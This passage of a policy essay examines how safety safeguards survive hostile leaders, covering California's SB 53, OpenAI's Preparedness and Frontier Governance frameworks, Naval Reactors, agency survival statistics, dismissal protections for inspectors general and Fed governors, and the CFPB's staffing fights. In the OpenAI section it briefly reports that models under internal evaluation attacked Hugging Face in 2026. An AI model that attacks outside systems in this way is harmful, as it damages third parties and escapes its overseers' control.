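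Putting safety requirements into a statute can mean accepting weaker ones, as the history of SB 53 shows. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a bill that directly regulated how companies operate, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 relied on disclosure instead, and legislators softened it further. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of models they use internally confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. To repeal the law, a bill would have to pass both chambers of the state legislature and go to the governor, though Congress could also override it with a federal law.

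### OpenAI's two frameworks

If a company can write its own enforceable rules, its lawyers have a reason to make them modest. OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks provide an unusually direct way to examine this. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's voluntary policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the one it has named as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on advanced AI.

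| Item | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological; cyber; manipulation; loss of control |
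| Most dangerous capability level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express halt; no deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal models | Covers major new agents used only inside the company, and development at the most dangerous level | Mainly external releases; internal use in some cases |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it judges deeper testing necessary and it is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
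| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards, then makes recommendations | Recommendations inform the justification for accepting a risk |
| If a rival is less careful | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions | No equivalent clause |
| Changing the document | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides; review at least yearly | Legal staff oversee changes; two boards or committees see material ones; reasons published within 30 days |

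Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older, voluntary one. The best evidence for this is that the newer framework omits OpenAI's commitment to stop development at the most dangerous level of cyber capability. Both documents describe that level in almost the same words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The newer framework also covers internal models more narrowly, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still under evaluation inside OpenAI.

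Some of the other differences are smaller than the campaign suggests. The Preparedness Framework never required outside testing of every dangerous model, since OpenAI judged when a deployment warranted it. The Safety Advisory Group also could not block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and may reject its advice or decide without it. The newer framework also refers readers to the older one for details of how the company makes deployment decisions.

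The enforceable framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in several respects. It covers far smaller disasters because California's definition does, although OpenAI mentions only deaths and the statute also counts serious injuries. It also includes manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework called "persuasion" until OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, a decision that Fortune (2025) reported drew criticism at the time. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no risk levels for it. The enforceable framework also has a stricter procedure for making changes.

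The comparison partly supports the worry. OpenAI promised as much as before or more where lawmakers specified something, such as the size of the harm or the deadline for publishing changes. But when they left the content to the company, it tended to keep its firmest promises out of the document it could be penalized for violating. It did not withdraw those promises, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Neither company has said that fear of penalties shaped this division, and a document written for regulators would follow their categories anyway. Anthropic also weakened its pause commitment in its voluntary policy, so enforceability cannot explain every weakened promise.

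The August 2026 slowdown tested the voluntary halt. OpenAI thought Astra, its next model, might have reached the critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI had stopped a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, while others continued under the new controls. According to Not For Private Gain, the largest run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the critical threshold.

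OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached this level, but it had not done so. It therefore chose the safeguards for Astra during the emergency and decided for itself when they were good enough for work to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newest practices at the end of September. The voluntary policy helped to produce a costly slowdown, which counts in its favour, but nobody outside OpenAI had a clear right to insist on the full halt. California can penalise some misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the framework whose breach it can punish directly did not include the halt.

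### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, shows how a government can move a safeguard from a weak legal form to a strong one. The programme designs, builds and oversees the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It also sets their safety standards and can restrict or stop a reactor's operation. The Navy says its ships have never had a reactor accident.

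Admiral Hyman Rickover built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose work on naval reactors later passed to the Department of Energy, so a superior in one who disliked his decisions had to reckon with his authority in the other. Strong allies in Congress also helped keep him in office long after the normal retirement age. Much of this protection was personal, so a successor would not automatically inherit it.

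Navy Secretary John Lehman pressed for Rickover's retirement, and Rickover left on January 31, 1982, at age 82. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 the next day. It kept the two posts under one director, who had to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. A naval officer in the job would be nominated for the rank of full admiral. The director would serve for eight years, as long as two full presidential terms, and have direct access to the secretaries of both departments. The secretaries could end the term early only if both agreed.

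At this point any president could revoke the order, as was true of Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress changed this with one sentence in the defence authorisation act of October 1984, which kept the order in force "until changed by law", so a president could no longer cancel it alone. Congress acted less than three years after the order was signed, while the president who had signed it was still in office and before anyone had seriously attacked it. Supporters of the AI order had about half as long before a hostile president took office, and they never obtained a similar provision.

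The largest later change came in 1999. After allegations of Chinese spying at American weapons laboratories, Congress reorganised the Energy Department's nuclear work under a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. Naval Reactors moved into the agency, and the programme's director now reports to the Energy Secretary through the agency's head. Congress limited the effect of this extra layer by preserving the director's direct access to the secretary and restating that the 1982 order remained in force. The programme therefore kept its main powers through the reorganisation.

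The eight-year term has been less rigid in practice. John Richardson became director in 2012 but left in 2015 to serve as Chief of Naval Operations. His promotion was not hostile, but it shows that a fixed term does not stop a leader from moving a director to a better job. Company leaders can empty a safety post the same way.

The statute probably helped the programme survive this long. But no president since 1982 has openly tried to abolish Naval Reactors, so by the test set out earlier, the case is weak evidence of how the law would hold up under attack. The Navy also has a strong reason of its own to keep the programme, because a reactor accident could kill sailors, close foreign ports to American ships and endanger the submarine fleet. A safety team at an AI company often asks managers to give up revenue for a benefit that goes mostly to outsiders, so the same legal form might be much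 less durable there.

### What survival statistics can and cannot show

Researchers have tried to get beyond single cases by measuring how long agencies, programmes, laws and constitutions last. Much of this work uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that something ends in a given period if it has survived until then. If 100 offices open and 10 close in the first year, the hazard for that year is 10 per cent. If 9 of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the hazard is still 10 per cent, even though fewer closed. The method can also include offices that are still open when the study ends, whose full lifespans are still unknown.

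Estimates of how often US government agencies end differ widely. The figures that were long the best known, from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), suggested that they almost never do. Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, which implies that an average of about 0.3 per cent ended each year. But in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

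Part of the gap comes from how the two samples were drawn. Kaufman started with organisations that already existed in 1923, so he missed those that had opened and closed before then or between his two dates. Lewis followed agencies from their creation and so included short-lived ones, which makes his figure more relevant to a new safety office. He also found that agencies were at greater risk of closure when political control passed to opponents of the people who had created them. In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer.

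In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, year by year. They recorded changes in spending as well as terminations, which comes closer to measuring whether programmes kept functioning. Cuts and closures were common, and were more likely when the balance of parties in the current Congress differed greatly from that in the Congress that had passed the programme.

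Repeals of major laws follow a related pattern. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) applied the same type of analysis to landmark US laws between 1951 and 2006. *Congress in Reverse* (2020), which he wrote with Nathaniel Birkhead, extended the work to repeals since 1877 and found that repeal is most likely when a majority party is united and has recently regained power after a long time in the minority. A founder can't control either condition but can watch for them. A statutory safeguard is in the most danger soon after its opponents return to office, when they have the votes to repeal laws they have wanted to undo for years.

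National constitutions, the strongest form in the table, are often short-lived. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) estimated that constitutions written since 1789 had a median lifespan of 19 years, equivalent to about 3.6 per cent ending each year if the risk were constant. Typical lifespans ranged from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. The legal form was the same in both places, so most of that difference must come from something else, such as wars, coups or the strength of other institutions. They also found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend, more detailed and more inclusively drafted. An extremely rigid safeguard may therefore be less durable than one that opponents can adjust without destroying it.

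None of these figures shows that moving a given safeguard from a policy to a statute would make it last longer. Legislators are more likely to pass a statute for something that already has broad support, and that support may be what keeps it in place. The overall hazard can also fall over time without any office becoming safer. If 50 sturdy offices each have a 2 per cent chance of closing in any year, and 50 fragile ones each have a 20 per cent chance, the overall hazard in the first year is 11 per cent. After ten years most of the fragile offices have closed, and the hazard among those left is about 4 per cent.

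A fairer comparison would follow safeguards with similar support but different legal forms under the same hostile leader. The start of the second Trump administration comes close, though the safeguards differed in many other ways. The president revoked the AI order on his own authority on his first day. He could not lawfully repeal the legal basis of the US Agency for International Development alone, because Congress had recognised the agency in statute, yet officials began removing nearly all its staff within weeks. The statute made the agency harder to abolish but did far less to protect its employees' jobs.

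## Protecting the person in charge from dismissal

A statute can preserve an office without protecting the person who runs it. If a hostile leader can dismiss that person and choose the replacement, the office may keep its staff, money and powers but stop objecting to anything the leader does. Removal protection is any rule that limits when, why or how someone can dismiss an office-holder.

A designer has to decide who appoints the person in charge, for how long, who may dismiss them, on what grounds and with what notice, and what a court can do if a leader breaks the rules. These choices depend on one another. A fixed term gives no security by itself. As the Supreme Court noted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), if a president can dismiss an official at any time, the end date only limits how long the official may stay. The same is true if an AI company appoints a head of safety for five years but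 lets the chief executive dismiss that person at will. A renewable term also gives an official who wants a second one a reason to please whoever decides on renewal.

| Office | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss | Grounds and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a US department | President, with Senate consent | None | President | Any grounds; 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons |
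| Member of the Federal Trade Commission | President, with Senate consent | 7 years | President | Listed causes until June 2026; now any grounds |
| Governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | President, with Senate consent | 14 years | President | Cause, after notice and a hearing |
| Comptroller General, head of Congress's audit office | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | 15 years, not renewable | Congress | Impeachment, or a joint resolution on listed grounds after a hearing |
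| South Africa's Public Protector | President, on the National Assembly's recommendation | 7 years, not renewable | Two-thirds of the National Assembly, after which the president must act | Misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, after a committee's finding |

### Inspectors general before 2025

Congress put inspectors general into 12 federal departments and agencies in 1978 and later extended the system to most of the government. The Inspector General Act required presidents to choose them for integrity and professional ability, without regard to party. It also let the president dismiss them for any reason, as long as the president told Congress the reason. Ronald Reagan dismissed every sitting inspector general on taking office in January 1981, then reappointed some after members of Congress complained.

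In 2008 Congress required presidents to send it their reasons in writing at least 30 days before dismissing an inspector general. The following year President Obama dismissed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. Obama wrote that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Walpin. The White House gave senators a fuller explanation only after they objected. Walpin spent the notice period on paid leave. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2011.

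President Trump used almost the same wording in April 2020 to dismiss Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. According to a judge's later account, reported by Law & Crime, Congress amended the Act again in 2022 after several dismissals for which the only stated reason was a loss of confidence. The amendment required presidents to give "detailed and case-specific reasons", restricted the use of forced leave during the notice period, and required any temporary replacement to come from within the inspectors general's offices.

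Congress never limited the grounds for dismissing an inspector general. The House passed bills in 2007 and 2021 that would have done so, but neither restriction became law. A president who followed the procedure could therefore still dismiss an inspector general for unwelcome findings.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities" and that their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Trump had not given Congress the notice or reasons that the Act required. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for the Departments of Defense, State and Veterans Affairs.

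The government argued that the notice rule did not limit the power to dismiss. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* quotes government lawyers as saying that the two provisions were in separate sentences "with no grammatical connection between them". On this reading, a president who ignored the notice rule would break the law, but the dismissal would still take effect. The government also argued that the limits were unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government's position. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed a brief for him arguing that presidents could dismiss inspectors general at will and that a ruling for the plaintiffs would make the executive branch less accountable.

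Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found the violation obvious but refused to reinstate the inspectors. To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later judgment could not put right. Reyes reasoned that the president could have obeyed the Act by writing to Congress on January 24 and then lawfully dismissed all of them on February 23. Each inspector had therefore lost 30 days in office because of the violation, and if she reinstated them, he could give notice and dismiss them again.

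This reasoning fits the inspectors' losses better than the purpose of the rule. The notice period gives members of Congress time to question the reasons for a dismissal and press the White House while the official is still in place. Having to write a detailed case against each of 17 people might also have led the president to spare a few. The inspectors argued that weaker oversight would lead to wrongdoing that harmed the public, but Reyes treated the missing notice as an ordinary breach of a statute. Congress had written the rule for its own benefit but left enforcement to the dismissed officials, who had the least to gain from the notice.

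As of July 22, 2026, the docket showed no appeal. Reyes had paused the case until the Supreme Court decided how far Congress could limit dismissals. Reyes then told both sides to prepare arguments on the remaining claims, including back pay. The inspectors had not returned to office or won any money.

Meanwhile, the president was filling their posts. By late September 2025 the Senate had approved Cheryl Mason as inspector general for Veterans Affairs, where she had been a senior adviser to the secretary. For the Labor Department, the president nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican member of Congress. The 1978 Act's requirement to ignore party affiliation has proved hard to enforce, because a president can usually cite something in a nominee's career as relevant experience.

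The 2022 limit on temporary replacements also gave little protection. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Government Executive reports that the president replaced her and the acting heads of two other offices. This was lawful as long as the replacements already worked for an inspector general, and a president will probably find someone suitable among the thousands who do.

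The effect on the offices' output is harder to measure. Large audits often take a year or more, so many reports published in 2025 finished work that the dismissed inspectors had begun. The savings that the offices claim also vary greatly from year to year, because a few big findings can account for most of the total. A more useful comparison would count new investigations of senior officials before and after the dismissals, and how many led to published findings, because an office could keep producing routine audits of travel expenses at its old rate while avoiding every subject that might anger the president.

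### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Congress had given members of many regulatory commissions stronger protection than it gave inspectors general. The president could dismiss them only for cause, usually defined as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, without giving any of the permitted reasons. The Court ruled that Congress could protect the commissioners because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

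In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. Nobody can carry out all the laws alone, so other officials exercise that power on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do only if the president can dismiss them. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and Roberts classed all of this as executive work. The opinion also relies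 on history, particularly the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments and, in the majority's view, accepted that presidents could dismiss their heads.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, answered that the Constitution contains no general rule on dismissal and that the evidence from 1789 was much less clear than the majority claimed. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had together built such agencies over the previous 140 years. Under the old rule, presidents kept considerable control because they could still dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly. She also pointed out that dismissal can defeat other safeguards. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party, but a president who dismisses everyone from the other party can leave only members of his own.

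The dissent makes the stronger case about the practical effects. Staggered terms and seats for both parties do little to restrain a leader who can fire the members at will. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared part of this concern, warning that Congress had given these agencies enormous powers, perhaps on the assumption that they would be independent, and that presidents would now control all of them. To take the powers back, Congress would probably have to override a veto, which requires two-thirds of each house.

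The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still restrain such agencies, for example by requiring a quorum, or a vote large enough to need support from both parties, before an agency acts. Whether such a rule helps a safety function depends on what happens when the agency cannot act. If a reactor can't start without a commission's approval, a president who breaks the quorum by dismissing most of the commissioners also blocks the reactor. But if the reactor can run unless the commission orders it to stop, breaking the quorum leaves the commission unable to stop it.

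### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court decided by five votes to four that Lisa Cook could remain a governor of the Federal Reserve while she fought her dismissal. A housing official had accused her of mortgage fraud, alleging that she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence before she joined the board. Cook denied wrongdoing. Trump called for her resignation on social media and sent her a letter of dismissal on August 25, 2025. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

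The government accepted that the Federal Reserve Act's for-cause rule was constitutional, but said that courts could not review the president's judgment of what counted as cause. The majority disagreed. It did not fully define "cause", but said that it would depend partly on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. Because governors have a fixed term and can lose their posts only for cause, the president also had to tell Cook what the evidence was, how she could respond and by when, and a post demanding that she resign did not meet this standard.

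Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, justified treating the Federal Reserve differently on historical grounds. The majority saw it as a modern version of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which operated largely outside presidential control. The founding generation had feared that politicians would manipulate the currency for short-term gain.

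Justices on both sides of the *Slaughter* decision doubted this distinction. Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. Justice Thomas thought the rule should apply to the Federal Reserve as well. Justice Barrett objected to settling the question in this case, and she saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The historical argument is of little use to anyone designing a new safety agency, because an office that tests AI models has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

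In both Cook's case and that of the inspectors general, the president had skipped a required procedure and remained free to try again properly, but the results were very different. If Trump dismisses Cook again after a hearing, a court can still decide whether his reasons are good enough. Once a president has given proper notice about an inspector general, a court has no list of permitted reasons to apply. A procedural rule protects an official much better when the law also limits the grounds for dismissal.

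### Offices with an uncertain future

The *Slaughter* decision directly covered only the FTC, but its reasoning threatens protections against dismissal at many other bodies. Sotomayor's list of these bodies includes the commissions that regulate nuclear power, energy and dangerous consumer products, and the board that investigates chemical disasters. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the president had already dismissed Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The Court left open what happens to judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

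It also said little about inferior officers, who work under the supervision of someone more senior. In June 2026 the full bench of a federal appeals court agreed to hear the cases of two dismissed immigration judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The administration argues that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction.

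A broad ruling for the administration could affect inspectors general whom their own agencies appoint. The Postal Service's inspector general, for example, has a seven-year term and can lose the post only for cause and with the written agreement of at least seven of the service's governors. On paper, this design is much stronger than the one that failed in January 2025. The Court has not ruled on this design, and it did not decide whether Congress could require a president to give notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general.

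### Watchdogs that answer to the legislature

The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an example. The leading example of such a body is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term. Congress can end the term early by impeachment, or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty. A president can veto the resolution but cannot dismiss the Comptroller General without Congress.

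The second Trump administration partly tested this arrangement. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, tried to send staff into the GAO. The office refused because it belonged to the legislative branch. It also found several times that year that the administration had unlawfully withheld money approved by Congress. Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General, stayed until his term ended in December 2025, and a senior GAO official, Orice Williams Brown, became the acting head. By law, the GAO itself chooses the temporary replacement, so the president cannot use the method he used at the Education Department.

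This security limits the GAO's powers. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General decide on binding budget cuts, because Congress could not give executive power to an official it could dismiss. The GAO can publish a finding that the president has broken the law, but an administration that disagrees can often carry on. A safety agency built on this model could inspect and report, but could not shut down a dangerous project.

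South Africa combined strong protection from dismissal with stronger powers. Its Public Protector investigates misconduct in government and can order officials to correct it. In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home, including a swimming pool and a cattle enclosure. She told him to repay part of the cost. Senior members of his party, the African National Congress (ANC), attacked the report, a deputy minister accused Madonsela of working for the CIA, and the National Assembly backed a rival report that cleared Zuma.

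Dismissing Madonsela would have taken 267 votes in the 400-seat Assembly. The ANC had 264 seats when she published the report and 249 after the election that May, so it could not dismiss her without votes from other parties. In March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that her orders were binding unless a court set them aside, and Zuma later repaid 7.8 million rand. She completed her seven-year term that October.

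The protection was weaker when a successor was chosen. The Assembly could recommend a new Public Protector with only 60 per cent of its members, or 240 votes, which the ANC could supply alone, and it chose Busisiwe Mkhwebane. Courts overturned several of her reports, and in 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order making her pay part of the legal costs of one case herself. After proceedings that lasted more than three years, the Assembly removed her in September 2023 by 318 votes to 43, about a month before her term would have ended.

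Once those proceedings were under way, the president could suspend Mkhwebane without a vote. Cyril Ramaphosa did so in June 2022, a day after she announced an investigation into him, and she never returned to work. Her supporters called the suspension retaliation, although the Constitutional Court later upheld it. A rule that makes dismissal difficult also needs to limit suspension, because otherwise a leader can keep the official out of office for most of the dismissal process.

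### Democratic control and distance

The best argument for letting elected leaders dismiss officials is that voters need to know whom to blame. If a protected regulator closes a safe factory, the people who lose their jobs can't vote the regulator out, and a president can truthfully say that the decision was someone else's. Roberts also argued that officials insulated from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. Insulation may therefore change which politicians influence an office without making it neutral. As Mkhwebane's record shows, a country that protects a watchdog may also have to live with a bad one for years.

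Watchdogs need independence from leaders because leaders have an interest in what they find. Voters cannot punish a president for misconduct that nobody has reported, and an inspector who expects to be dismissed for reporting it may avoid investigating it. The threat of dismissal can work even if the leader never carries it out. The Supreme Court accepted this point in Cook's case, saying that a governor who could lose her job over any alleged misstep would have that in mind when deciding how to vote.

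The argument from accountability is much weaker against officials who investigate and report than against those who issue binding orders. Protecting an inspector gives voters more information and leaves decisions with the people they elected. A safety function that can stop a project takes some of those decisions away, so its critics have a better case for keeping it under elected leaders' control. One compromise is to let the leader overrule a stop order, but only in a signed and published decision, and to give strong protection to the official who reports on the consequences. This gives up some safety but makes clear who took the risk.

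### What each rule bought

The 30-day rule did not delay dismissals in 2025, because the president ignored it and no court made him start again. But even a short delay can help if the official has useful powers. Hampton Dellinger headed the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, and the law allowed his dismissal only for cause. Trump dismissed him on February 7, 2025, but a judge restored him within days. Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025) reports that an appeals court let the dismissal take effect on March 5. In those few weeks, Dellinger challenged the mass dismissal of new federal employees, and the day he lost his post, a review board ordered the Agriculture Department to take back nearly 6,000 of them for 45 days.

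The requirement to give reasons for a dismissal has mostly produced publicity. It helped senators get a fuller account of Walpin's dismissal, and vague explanations in 2020 gave Congress a reason to tighten the law. But publicity rarely returned anyone to office. The main exception was in 1981, when Reagan rehired some of the inspectors general he had dismissed. He was at the start of his term and needed support in Congress for much else.

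Pay has been a more common remedy than reinstatement. Humphrey died a few months after his dismissal, and the 1935 decision won his estate only the salary for those months. The decision had a larger effect because later presidents generally respected the rule it set, until 2025. If the inspectors general eventually receive 30 days' pay, someone earning $210,000 a year would get about $17,000, and the government, not the president, would pay it.

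Company safety staff would usually be in the same position. The *Slaughter* ruling does not stop a company from promising its head of safety a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause. But American courts seldom force an employer to keep a senior manager it no longer wants, and normally award money for breach of contract instead. A large AI company could treat even a $5 million settlement as a modest expense.

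The officials who stayed in office were those whom the leader could not remove without satisfying a court or a legislature. Cook was still a governor ten months after her letter of dismissal because courts insisted on a hearing and could review the reasons. Madonsela and Dodaro finished their terms because a legislature held the power to dismiss them. A company can copy the second arrangement by letting only a body outside the chief executive's control dismiss or suspend the head of safety and name any temporary replacement.

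## Protecting budget, staff and access to information

Even if nobody can dismiss the head of safety, a hostile leader can make the office ineffective by withholding staff, money and documents.

The best-documented example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that supervises lenders. Congress designed it in 2010 to withstand financial pressure from later Congresses, but it came closest to closing because of orders from its acting head in 2025.

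### Money from outside the annual budget

Most US agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year, which gives their opponents a regular chance to cut it. The CFPB instead draws on the Federal Reserve's earnings. The bureau's director decides how much is reasonably necessary, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

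A trade association of payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it, and the bureau's statute did both. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the bureau could fund itself indefinitely without returning to Congress.

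This was the second Supreme Court case the bureau had survived. It had also outlasted roughly 100 attempts by lawmakers to change its structure and funding, according to National Mortgage News' *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*. But the first case, in 2020, had allowed presidents to replace the director at will. The director alone decided how much money to request, and the law set a maximum for that request but no minimum.

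### The orders to stop work

President Trump dismissed the bureau's director, and an order to halt enforcement went out on February 3, 2025. On February 7, Trump put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in temporary charge. Vought stopped the supervision of lenders on February 8 and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. On February 10, he told employees to do no work without written approval.

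The fullest account of the effects is Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). The bureau and the Federal Reserve share an inspector general. Within days, the bureau dismissed all 182 employees on probation or fixed terms and moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. During one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period.

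Vought defended shrinking the bureau by telling Congress that he had found it "weaponized", according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). The bureau's leaders also described most of the lawsuits they had inherited as overreach, and many lenders agreed. The legal question was whether an acting director could shrink the agency so far on his own authority when Congress had not voted to close it.

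### The union's lawsuit

The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents most of the bureau's staff, sued on February 9, two days after Vought's appointment. Its speed mattered because an adviser at the bureau had told officials to send out mass layoff notices by February 14. On that day, Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an order, agreed to by both sides, that prevented them from doing so.

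On March 28 Jackson granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains one side while the case continues. It required the bureau to reinstate the dismissed employees, preserve its records, withdraw the contract terminations and stop enforcing the February 10 order. Two weeks later an appeals court loosened the injunction, letting the bureau dismiss employees if it first made a "particularized assessment" that it did not need them to carry out its statutory duties.

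Six days after that ruling, the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its 1,623 employees. Its chief legal officer and two other lawyers had concluded that 207 people could do all the work the law required. The supervision division would have shrunk from 453 people to 50. Jackson blocked the layoffs the next day, and by the end of April the appeals court had restored the ban on them.

In August 2025 a panel of the appeals court ruled for the bureau's leaders by two votes to one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Remands NTEU v. CFPB to District Court* (2026) explains that the panel did not think the union had challenged a final decision that a court can review. The dissenting judge, Cornelia Pillard, argued that the injunction kept the agency from being destroyed before the courts could decide the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to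 Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. The disagreement matters because a leader can hollow out an office through hundreds of small orders without ever signing a decision to close it, and a court may be able to save little of the office by the time the result is obvious.

The full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling in December 2025 and reheard the case. In March 2026 Vought approved a smaller plan, which would keep 556 employees and dismiss 618. The CFPB (2026) asked the court to let the plan proceed and said its leaders would not close the agency. In June the court sent the plan back to Jackson, who had to decide whether a bureau of that size could still maintain its complaint database, examine lenders and perform its other duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vought’s Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026).

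She has not had to answer yet, because the two sides asked her in their *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay of Proceedings* (2026) to wait until a permanent director could review the plan. She agreed, but the injunction stayed in force. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that on September 17 a Senate committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11, which sent the nomination to the full Senate. If the Senate does not confirm him, the pause ends in early January 2027. By September the lawsuit was 19 months old, and no court had given a final ruling on how far the bureau's leaders could shrink it.

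### How the money ran short

In November 2025, Vought made a different argument about the bureau's funding. The statute says that this funding comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The administration took this to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022 because of the interest it paid to banks, so on this reading it had no earnings to fund the bureau. Financial Services Perspectives (2025) reported Vought's conclusion that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026 and that he could not ask the Federal Reserve for more.

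Jackson rejected this argument on December 30. Mealey's *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted* (2026) quotes her calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. Ten days later Vought requested $145 million, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Government Executive (2026) reports that much of the workforce had been facing unpaid leave.

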